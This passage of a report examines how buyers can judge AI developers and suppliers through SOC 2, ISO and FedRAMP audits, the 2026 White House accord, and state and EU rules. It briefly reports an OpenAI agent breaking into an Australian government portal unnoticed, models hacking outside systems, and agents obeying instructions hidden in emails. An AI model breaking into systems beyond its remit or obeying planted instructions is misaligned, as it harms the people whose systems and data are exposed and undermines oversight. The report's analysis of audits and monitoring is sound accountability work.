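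| Full report or letter to the board | Directors and senior managers | Possibly the cause, and smaller problems that the SOC 2 report leaves out |
| SOC 2 report | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Two of four quarters missed, and what managers plan to do about it |
| SOC 3 report | Anyone | Nothing beyond the clean opinion |
| ISO certificate | Anyone | Nothing |
| Logo on a web page | Anyone | Nothing |

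A customer would most like to know whether anybody kept access that a review should have removed. Even the working papers may not show this, because the auditor only had to test whether the reviews took place. Directors can order someone to find out. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to outsiders.

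A SOC 2 report has a restricted list of intended readers. Discourse's list includes prospective customers who know enough to understand the report, so the payroll company would qualify. Anyone else who reads it has no rights against Schellman if the report is wrong.

The SOC 3 report is the version for the general public. Auditors often base it on the same tests as the SOC 2 report. According to PBMares' *SOC 3 Reports*, it keeps the auditor's opinion and management's assertion but leaves out the detailed tables of tests. A SOC 3 report on Discourse would therefore include the auditor's favorable opinion but not the missed reviews.

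The ISO certificate contains even less. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2026) for Discourse is dated 28 July, less than four weeks after the SOC 2 report. In it, Schellman warns that certification is no guarantee against breaches. A reader can't tell from the certificate whether the auditors recorded the missed reviews as a nonconformity.

A SOC logo doesn't identify the product or period audited. An AICPA notice in Intersective's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) allows a company to use the logo for 12 months after the date of its report. Larch's auditor signed in mid-August 2026, so Larch could display the logo until August 2027, when the audit's oldest evidence would be more than 19 months old.

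### What three visitors can get from OpenAI

Anyone can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate on its trust portal and check on another page which products each audit covers. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a website that tracks suppliers' certificates, also listed a public SOC 3 report in June 2026. None of this would show whether OpenAI failed any tests.

A small customer such as the payroll company can request access and log in to read the latest SOC 2 report, but it will probably have to accept conditions. Salesforce also distributes the report. Under the terms in Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*, a reader who must disclose it by law has to warn OpenAI first where possible, and OpenAI can enforce those terms itself. Under such an agreement, the payroll company's security officer could reject OpenAI over a failed test but probably couldn't warn another company about it. The payroll company's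 own clients, whose salaries are at stake, might have to request the report themselves.

A large customer can bargain for more, such as a meeting with the security team, answers about particular failed tests, or a contractual right to send its own auditor. OpenAI does not publish what it has agreed to. Size may help less than expected. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), an interview study of people involved in buying software at American universities, quotes one who had found that universities could influence the biggest suppliers only by acting together. Five interviewees also consulted other universities before buying. Small companies could do the same through a trade association, as long as they discussed their experience of a supplier and not its confidential report.

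### Testing the argument for secrecy

The usual argument for keeping audit reports confidential is that publishing them would help attackers, make auditors and managers less candid, and reveal trade secrets.

*Can customers see my SOC 2 report*, from the trade guide soc2auditors, claims that attackers can learn exactly what to probe from a public report. Discourse's report names the company's firewall software, database and password manager, and an attacker could guess from the missed reviews that some old accounts still work. These details could save an attacker a little time, though Discourse has less to hide than most companies because its source code is already public.

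A confidentiality agreement is also weak protection against a determined attacker. Suppose 5,000 people have a copy of a report and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 63%.

A supplier that sends its audit report to thousands of customers should assume that serious attackers can get it. The argument for keeping a report confidential is much stronger when the audit covers how a developer guards its model weights, because only a few people need to read that report.

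Publishing an audit report could plausibly make it less candid, since managers will argue harder over a finding that might embarrass them. The effect may be small for a SOC 2 report, because it already goes to customers, whose reaction managers have most reason to fear. Discourse had put the previous year's report on a public page, *CDCK Inc. SOC2 (Type II) Report*, so its managers and Schellman presumably expected the 2026 report to become public too. The 2026 report still includes the missed reviews. This is only one company, and nobody knows what a confidential version would have contained.

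Candour matters more in interviews and in reports to the board, where an employee may admit something that no record would show. American law has a useful compromise. When the overseer of the firms that audit listed companies criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not dealt with it by then. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problem as well as to dispute it. An AI auditor could treat a developer's weaknesses the same way.

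Developers have good reason to black out the parts of an audit that would reveal trade secrets, such as their training methods or how they divide their computing power, but that reason hardly applies to the number of access reviews they skipped.

Audit firms also have their own reason to keep reports confidential, since more readers means more people who might sue them. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of Danish software companies, found that agreements with audit firms can bar a company from using its audit report in marketing. The concern is reasonable, but the same firms sign SOC 3 reports for anyone to read, so they evidently accept publishing an audit opinion if they control the wording.

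Together, these reasons justify withholding much of the detail in an audit, but not the scope, the conclusion or the number of failed tests.

### The comparison with company accounts

Anyone can download the annual report of a company listed in the United States and read the auditor's opinion on its accounts. The auditor's working papers stay private, as in a security audit, but the accounts are public. An investor who distrusts a clean opinion can compare sales, debts and cash with last year's figures or a competitor's. The public version of a SOC 2 examination has a clean opinion but few facts that a reader could use to question that opinion.

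American auditors of most listed companies must also describe any "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgement. Schellman could similarly add a paragraph explaining why two missed quarters out of four did not prevent a clean opinion for Discourse. A buyer could then decide whether the explanation was convincing.

### A one-page public summary

A developer could publish the main results of an audit and keep the details confidential. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A public summary for Larch could fit on one page:

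| Item | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Products covered | Chat product and API |
| Not covered | Email agent, training computers, cloud host |
| Criteria | SOC 2 security and confidentiality, including Larch's promise to delete data within 30 days |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Auditor | Name of the firm; third year; Larch chose it and paid $40,000 |
| Assurance level | SOC 2 Type 2, from samples of records; no attempted break-in |
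| Evidence requested but refused | None |
| Conclusion | Unqualified opinion |
| Failed tests | One control out of 80: three of 25 access reviews late or unrecorded |
| Unresolved at publication | One |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or earlier if Larch replaces its login system |

The second line would help the payroll company most, because its officer would learn in a few seconds that nobody had audited the agent. For an audit of a whole AI developer, the assurance level could be one of the four AALs.

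Counting failed tests needs firm rules, because the same failures can honestly be counted in several ways. Discourse's report, for example, lists four missed reviews in two rows under three control numbers, and a company would naturally report two. The summary should therefore give the number of failures and the number of items tested.

If describing an unfixed weakness would help an attacker, the summary could include it only in the count of weaknesses until the company has fixed it, and describe it then. The auditor should sign the summary, since one written by the company alone would be another self-assessment.

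### Judging developers from public material

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is one of the most thorough attempts to judge AI developers from the outside. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came mainly from public documents, and also from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the experts, Robert Trager, also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits.

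Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, the area that includes outside testing. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The indicator "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations" covers whether outsiders checked the accuracy and quality of a developer's own tests of dangerous abilities. The entry for every company is "Not Mentioned". These entries are based only on the documents for one recent model from each company, so they don't reflect METR's published review of Anthropic's sabotage report, for example, which concerned an earlier model. A company marked "Not Mentioned" may also have had a review and kept it private.

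A company that commissioned such a review might see little change in its grade. The indicator is one of six in its area, and there are six areas. If the experts weighted the six indicators equally, which the institute does not require, this one would make up 1/36 of the overall score, and going from an F to an A on it would add only about 0.11 points.

The Index also describes who decides what outside testers may publish. OpenAI told the institute that a confidentiality agreement covers results from before a model's release, and that testers need the company's approval to publish them. They can publish freely about tests they run themselves on the released model. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, and Google DeepMind has the final say over its own summaries. Anthropic's testers may publish after the company has reviewed their work and possibly removed parts. A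 developer needs some control to protect secrets, but a buyer who reads a favourable summary can't see what the developer took out.

A buyer can learn very little about security from the Index. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how developers protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It also can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies control what they disclose, the institute struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency.

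Bharathan's comparison of the three leading developers also relied on public material but was much more favorable to them. It concentrated on security and the Index mostly on safety, so both could be right. But the result also depends on how a reader interprets missing information. The institute's experts disagreed about this when they graded companies' treatment of whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation.

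### Whether buyers read the reports

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many buyers read the audit reports they request. NCC Group, which sells security assessments, claims in *Is a SOC 2 report enough to assess a third party* that many organisations don't read past the first page, but gives no figures. In Compass' *What Are Buyers Actually Looking for in Your SOC 2 Type 2*, an auditor describes sending a buyer a 60-page report and getting a 200-question questionnaire back. The buyer may not have read the report, or may have found that it didn't answer the questions.

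The university interviews are better evidence, though they cover few institutions and mostly concern questionnaires. One interviewee said their university had too few security staff to check every supplier's statements. Another preferred to see the SOC 2 report and the penetration test as well, because suppliers fill in the questionnaires themselves. Some departments avoided any review by buying $40-a-month online software without telling the purchasing office.

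Reports that share the same text also suggest that few people read them closely. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, a director at Schellman says that any five reports from certain cheap providers, which compete with Schellman, are identical apart from the client's logo. A buyer with many small suppliers could have noticed this.

Buyers have an understandable reason to skim audit reports. If the payroll company has 30 suppliers and each sends 60 pages a year, reading everything at two minutes a page takes 60 hours. Reading only the opinion, the scope and the failed tests, perhaps ten pages per supplier, takes ten hours. In Discourse's report, the failed tests and management's response are on the last page, so a reader who stopped after the auditor's opinion would see only a passing reference to "exceptions noted".

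A developer could measure readership by hiding a small reward in the middle of its report. PC Pitstop, a software company, once hid an offer of money in a licence agreement, and the first person claimed it after about four months and some 3,000 downloads. Professional buyers presumably read more carefully than people installing free software, and a similar test would show how much more carefully.

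Software may soon do much of the reading. In a survey reported in *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026), more than half of organisations used AI when vetting outside companies, but only 38% tracked how those companies used or governed AI. An AI model could read all 1,800 of the payroll company's pages, list the failed tests and flag any wording that two suppliers share. The officer should check the confidentiality terms before uploading a supplier's report, because sharing it with another company's AI service could break them.

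## Government rules and pledges that call for outside audits

The payroll company can ask a large AI developer for an independent audit, but with 200 employees it can hardly insist on one. Governments could, but the US federal government has so far settled for a promise that six companies made at the White House in September 2026. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws, although the two state laws require developers to describe their outside checks without requiring them to have any.

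### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip-maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

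The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters to business buyers because both sell other developers' models from their own data centres. A company that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft sends its prompts to a firm that has made no commitments under the accord.

The signatories agreed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
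2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal shows what each layer of oversight could add. OpenAI's monitoring should have caught its agent in June, and the internal team should have asked why it didn't. An outside auditor could have tested whether that monitoring worked. The board committee could have asked why Australia heard nothing for 83 days.

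The fourth layer, a committee of independent directors, may matter most when managers don't want to listen, because it would give staff somewhere else to take safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

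The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It runs to fewer than 400 words and includes no way to hold a company liable for breaking it, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard point out that the companies already do some of these things or had promised to, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

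### The dates set in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed some. Stan gives them as follows:

| By | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
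| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. Even the lightest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale takes a few weeks to a few months, so an auditor who starts on 31 December is unlikely to have much to report by the end of January. The first board reviews will probably be based mainly on what each company's own staff say.

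The auditor's job also seems to have shifted. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing a model every month without looking at the company's controls. Each company's contract with its auditor will presumably settle which job the auditor does, and outsiders may not see that contract.

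The Jerusalem Post's report on the meeting named no auditor for any of the six companies.

The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of the task force's leaders is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force told the companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Such warnings could help business customers indirectly, if companies that must tell the government within days find it harder to keep customers waiting for months. But the warnings would go to the government, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

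### What the accord leaves open

Desai, whose firm wants to carry out these assessments, notes that the accord does not specify who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could therefore help a developer design its controls and then assess them. Financial auditors of listed American companies are not allowed to do this, because people are unlikely to find fault with their own work.

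The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows very different kinds of checks. A company could say it had kept the promise after hiring an accounting firm to spend six months on its records, or after giving a testing group three days with a model, which is how long Apollo Research had with OpenAI's Astra.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary published by Federal News Network, argues for rules partly because careful auditors need protection from cheaper, careless competitors. The argument is self-interested but probably right. If a three-day check and a six-month audit get the same line in a press release, a company under pressure to launch has little reason to pay for the longer one.

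Financial independence may not be enough to make an evaluator acceptable. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. An evaluator with strong views about AI risk may still test a model well, and publishing its methods and raw results would let sceptics check the work.

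However, none of the four commitments involves publishing anything. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the board, so a buyer may learn only that an audit took place.

The accord also seems to leave out most of what the payroll company cares about. It lists cybersecurity among the dangers that a model might pose, alongside biological and chemical ones, and the auditor is supposed to check the controls over those dangers. None of the four layers mentions customers' files, employees' logins or stolen model weights. A company could choose to include them, and a thorough auditor might argue that a developer can't control a model that somebody else has copied. But a buyer should assume that an audit under the accord leaves out information security until the developer shows otherwise.

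### The arguments over a voluntary start

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and that the vice president praised this preference on the day of the signing. Trump argued that models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. His argument has some merit, since Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a law that fixed particular tests could soon be out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had already made the ideas in a House AI task force's report obsolete, though the report was less than two years old.

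A voluntary deal can also move faster than a law. The companies went from signing the accord to agreeing on dates in about nine weeks, while Congress remained at an impasse. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, called it "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has pressed for slower development, also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

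The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave detailed tests out of the accord. It doesn't explain why the accord also lacks a rule against auditing your own work and a promise to publish the auditor's name, since both would be just as useful for next year's models.

Critics mostly object that nobody can enforce the accord. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that ignored it, and added that an audit would not stop incidents like those of 2026. He also thought companies could not simply dismiss such codes while calls for regulation were growing. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation instead. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That description does not quite fit the third commitment, which calls for an outsider, but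 the companies did agree to meet regularly and set the standards themselves.

More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, wanted more. Eight days before the signing, they called for compulsory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a model. The authority is private, but American law requires most stockbrokers to join it, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. An AI version without those powers would be closer to the regular meetings the companies have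 already promised.

### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new model. The framework must cover how the developer uses outside assessors, and the report must disclose how far they were involved, but the law does not require the developer to hire them. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

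Under SB 53, a developer's framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff. The law does not cover customer data, because its subject is catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, far more harm than the theft of one payroll company's records would cause.

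The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so developers might have no duty under this law to report other thefts.

SB 53 is more useful for its limits on published claims. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A claim about guarding unreleased weights therefore carries a legal risk in a California framework that it might not carry in a blog post. The risk is small, though, because the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, so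 a misled customer would need another legal basis for a claim.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it requires similar disclosures. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could in time develop more expertise than a prosecutor who deals with AI only occasionally.

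The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and developers that decline to sign it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

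The code requires both the developer's own staff and qualified independent outsiders to evaluate a model. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because so few qualified people are available, developers could use the second exception often. A developer that relies on it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

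The code also asks developers to state which attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. Anthropic's safety policy excludes sophisticated insiders, so an EU official might reasonably ask how Anthropic reconciles the two. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

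Proposals in Congress include SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, which OpenAI backs. None gives a buyer anything to rely on unless it becomes law, and Trump opposed federal legislation at the time of the accord. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws. If a future attempt succeeded, buyers could lose the disclosures that California and New York require.

| Rule | Who assesses | Who pays or licenses the assessor | Is security covered? | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
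|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | The developer hires; no licence | Mainly what models do to others | Nothing promised | None |
| SB 53 | The developer, which must disclose any outside help | The developer chooses and pays; no licence | Unreleased model weights | A framework and model reports, with some parts blacked out | $1 million per violation |
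| RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also test | The developer chooses and pays; no licence | The model, its weights and the computers that hold it | Summaries where needed; full reports go to EU officials | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
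| FedRAMP | An accredited assessor | The supplier pays; an outside body accredits | Yes, including the customer's data | A listing, but not the full report | Loss of the authorisation |

### FedRAMP and the government as a buyer

The American government is also a customer, with far more bargaining power than the payroll company. Under FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, a supplier normally needs authorisation before federal agencies put their data on its computers. FedRAMP applies to the services that agencies use, while the Pentagon's suspended plan for outside checks applied to contractors' own systems.

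In the traditional process, the supplier writes a plan describing its system and every control. An accredited assessor, whom the supplier pays, tests the controls and tries to break in. A government official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Afterwards the supplier scans for weaknesses every month, and an assessor returns each year.

A SOC 2 auditor checks controls that the company designed for itself, whereas FedRAMP uses a government list. The list has 323 controls for services where a breach would do serious harm (the "Moderate" level) and 410 for those where it would do severe harm ("High"). Services at the same level face much the same requirements, which makes them easier to compare. FedRAMP also bars the firm that helped a supplier prepare from assessing it, a rule that Desai finds lacking in the accord. FedRAMP still follows the auditee-pays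 model, but the government official who reads the report works for the customer and is not paid by the supplier.

Since 2025 FedRAMP has been introducing a faster route, called 20x, in which suppliers provide more automated evidence and less written description. Automated evidence can show every day whether a setting is still on, but it is less help in judging whether the supplier chose the right settings.

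Several AI models reached the government through larger cloud services. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gained authorisation at the High level in Microsoft's government cloud in 2024. Amazon gained the same authorisation for Anthropic's Claude models on its government cloud in 2025. Google's Gemini assistant for office work is also authorised at the High level, as part of Google's own service.

For the first two, the assessors checked the cloud company's hosting. Their work gives little evidence about the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves, which receive the prompts of businesses that buy directly from the developer. Developers can also seek authorisation for their own services, and FedRAMP's public Marketplace lists each authorised service and its level. A buyer has to check that the listing covers the exact service it is buying, because the government version may run on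 separate computers and follow stricter rules than the version sold to everyone else.

FedRAMP assessors test access controls, encryption, logging and recovery from failures. They do not normally measure how often an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. Like the payroll company, an agency that bought Larch's email agent would not normally get this measurement from the audit.

### What reaches the payroll company

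Almost none of this applies to Larch itself. It trains no frontier model, earns far less than $500 million and did not sign the accord. If it doesn't sell to the government, it has no reason to seek a FedRAMP authorisation, which can cost a small supplier more than its whole security budget. For assurance about how Larch stores pay records, the security officer still relies on Larch's SOC 2 report and the contract.

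The rules are more useful for judging the developer whose model Larch rents. If that developer signed the accord, the officer can ask it in January who its auditor is, whether the audit includes information security, and whether customers will see the conclusion. Answering all three questions would go beyond what the accord requires. If the developer only confirms that it has hired an auditor, the officer will know that it kept its promise but not how it protects customers' data.

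The officer can download the developer's California framework for free and rely on it somewhat more than on a blog post, at least for what it says about unreleased model weights. It won't help the officer judge how the developer handles prompts. The EU's rules should make outside testing of the model itself more likely, and they expose the developer to a much larger fine. But the officer will usually see a summary at most, and can't assume that the testers tested anything like a payroll agent with a login to salary records.

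FedRAMP is the best of these for the officer's main worry, whether strangers can get at the data. If Larch can run its agent on a FedRAMP-authorised cloud service, the officer could ask for that in the contract, and ask which of the government's required settings would also apply to a commercial customer. The cloud company may charge more for those settings. The officer would then have independent evidence about the computers the agent runs on, but would still need to test the agent itself by sending it hostile emails.

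## Whether independent assurance changes what business buyers do

Larch pays for its SOC 2 report because it expects the report to win customers. In the lemons example, a sound supplier could afford a strict audit only because buyers would pay more after seeing the result. If real buyers ignore audits, a careful supplier that pays for one has higher costs than its careless rivals. Researchers have spent decades studying whether audits influence buyers in manufacturing. They have studied this more recently in information security and hardly at all in AI.

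### Four ways an audit could change a sale

The payroll company might refuse to consider any agent whose supplier has no SOC 2 report. It might instead consider every supplier but sign sooner with an audited one, because the report covers questions that would otherwise take weeks of emails to settle. It might also pay an audited supplier more, or use the agent more widely after signing, for instance by connecting it to live pay records instead of a test copy.

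These effects are hard to tell apart in a supplier's accounts. Suppose Larch approaches 100 companies. Half of them consider the agent, a fifth of those buy it, and each customer pays $30 a month for each of 50 users. Larch then earns 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 × $30 = $15,000 a month. If 60 companies consider the agent instead of 50 because Larch has a SOC 2 report, monthly revenue rises to $18,000. Revenue would also rise to $18,000 if 50 companies still considered the agent but the report let Larch charge $36 per user, or led each customer to add ten users.

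If all ten customers sign two months earlier because of the report, Larch earns an extra $30,000 this year and nothing extra next year. Someone who studied Larch for only 12 months might wrongly conclude that the report had brought in new business.

If buyers only check that a supplier has an audit report, the supplier has an incentive to get the cheapest one they will accept, as many of Delve's clients seem to have done. A supplier would pay for a stricter audit only if buyers would then pay more for its product or use it more widely.

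### Why sales figures can mislead

Certified companies often sell more than uncertified ones, but they may have been stronger to begin with. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* studied Indian companies that wrote software for foreign clients between 1997 and 2002. The more cost-effective and export-oriented companies were more likely to get certified under the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which rates how well a company organises its software development. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would therefore have overstated the effect of certification.

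Certification can also improve a company in ways its customers never see. Dick reviewed research on ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, and concluded that lower waste is the benefit one can safely attribute to the standard itself. A factory that wastes less can cut its prices and sell more, even if no customer cares about the certificate.

Sometimes a supplier finds a customer before it gets an audit. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmarking Report* (2024), by an American accounting firm, found that suppliers most often got a SOC report because a customer or vendor had requested it. Suppose a bank chooses Larch on condition that it gets a SOC 2 report by June, and starts paying in July. The report affected that sale, since the bank would not have bought without it, but it did not attract the bank, which had chosen Larch before the report existed.

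A certificate can't explain why buyers choose one supplier over another if every serious supplier has it. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a large stake in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business use of language models had fallen from 50% in late 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%. Both companies offered SOC 2 reports by 2025, so having a report can't explain this shift. Buyers might still have rejected either company if it had lost its report.

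The timing of Anthropic's growth doesn't show that its ISO 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, contributed to it. In the few months after the announcement, Anthropic also released two generations of models that were popular with programmers, and Menlo attributed the growth mostly to how well the models wrote code.

### Factories and software firms

The best evidence that customers respond to certificates comes from the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, which includes ISO 9001. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King, in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), followed American factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers.

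One would expect that last result if buyers were using the certificate as information. A customer that has bought from a factory for ten years learns little from a certificate, while a customer in another country may have no other information about the factory. The study can't fully rule out that managers sought certificates when they already expected to grow, but that would not obviously explain why the effect was larger where buyers knew less.

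*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the sales and employment of those that survived grew faster. The survival result is probably weaker evidence than the growth result, because a company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to spend money on a certificate.

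Javorcik and Sawada tried harder to deal with this problem in *The ISO 9000 Certification*, which uses data on Slovenian companies from 1987 to 2006. They paired each certified company with an uncertified one that had looked about equally likely to get certified, and compared how much each had changed. They found that certification raised sales, exports and employment, and raised profits only after a delay. This method accounts for differences that appear in the data, such as company size, but not for those that don't, such as an ambitious new manager who gets the certificate and also hires better salespeople.

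*The financial impact of a withdrawn ISO 9001 certificate* compared 143 Portuguese companies that had lost their certificates with similar companies and found no significant difference in sales growth or profitability, although losing a certificate should drive some customers away if having one attracts them. Perhaps the companies' customers already knew them well enough not to need the certificate, or never noticed it was gone. Companies may also have let certificates lapse because no customer was asking for them, in which case the study would understate what other companies stood to lose.

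There is less evidence on price. *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development* used data on 95 Indian software firms and their American clients. It concluded that ISO certification helped firms grow, and found partial support for the idea that certification also increased revenue for a firm of a given size, which could mean that clients paid more for the same work. Like a company buying an AI service, these clients were paying a distant supplier for work they could not easily watch. But they would usually find out if the software was bad, whereas a client may not learn for years, if ever, that a supplier stores passwords carelessly. Buyers are therefore less likely to discover from experience that a security certificate is misleading.

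### Studies of ISO 27001 and SOC 2

In a doctoral thesis, Podrecca compared 143 US-listed companies that got ISO 27001 certificates between 2005 and 2018 with companies that had no certificate. Podrecca matched each certified company with about seven uncertified ones that were roughly similar in size, had nearly the same sales growth two years before the certificate, and were in the same industry where possible.

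Podrecca reports how the certified companies' growth changed relative to the other group's from one year to another. The table converts those changes into the gap between the two groups in each year.

| Year | Extra sales growth of certified companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three years before the certificate | About 7 |
| Two years before | About 0, because of the matching |
| One year before | About 9 |
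| Year of the certificate | About 9 |
| One year after | About 6 |
| Two years after | About 11 |

Growth jumped in the year before the certificate, and Podrecca found no significant further rise after it. The thesis concludes that companies gain sales mainly while preparing for certification, which usually takes six to 18 months. A company might win customers by telling them a certificate is on its way.

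The first row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. The certified companies were already growing about seven points faster three years before the certificate, before most of them would have begun preparing for it. The matching then picked a year when their growth was level with the other companies', and afterwards they returned to growing faster. Podrecca reported no significant difference in the earlier period, but seems to have tested only for improvements, and growth had fallen between those two years. The sales figures therefore look more like evidence that fast-growing companies get certified than that certificates attract buyers.

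The certified companies' return on assets, a measure of profitability, also rose by about three percentage points more than expected in the two years after certification. The journal version of the study, *Information security and value creation*, associates the certificate with better profitability and labour productivity, and "partially" with sales. A company could become more profitable and productive by organising itself better, even if no customer knew about the certificate.

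#### Share prices

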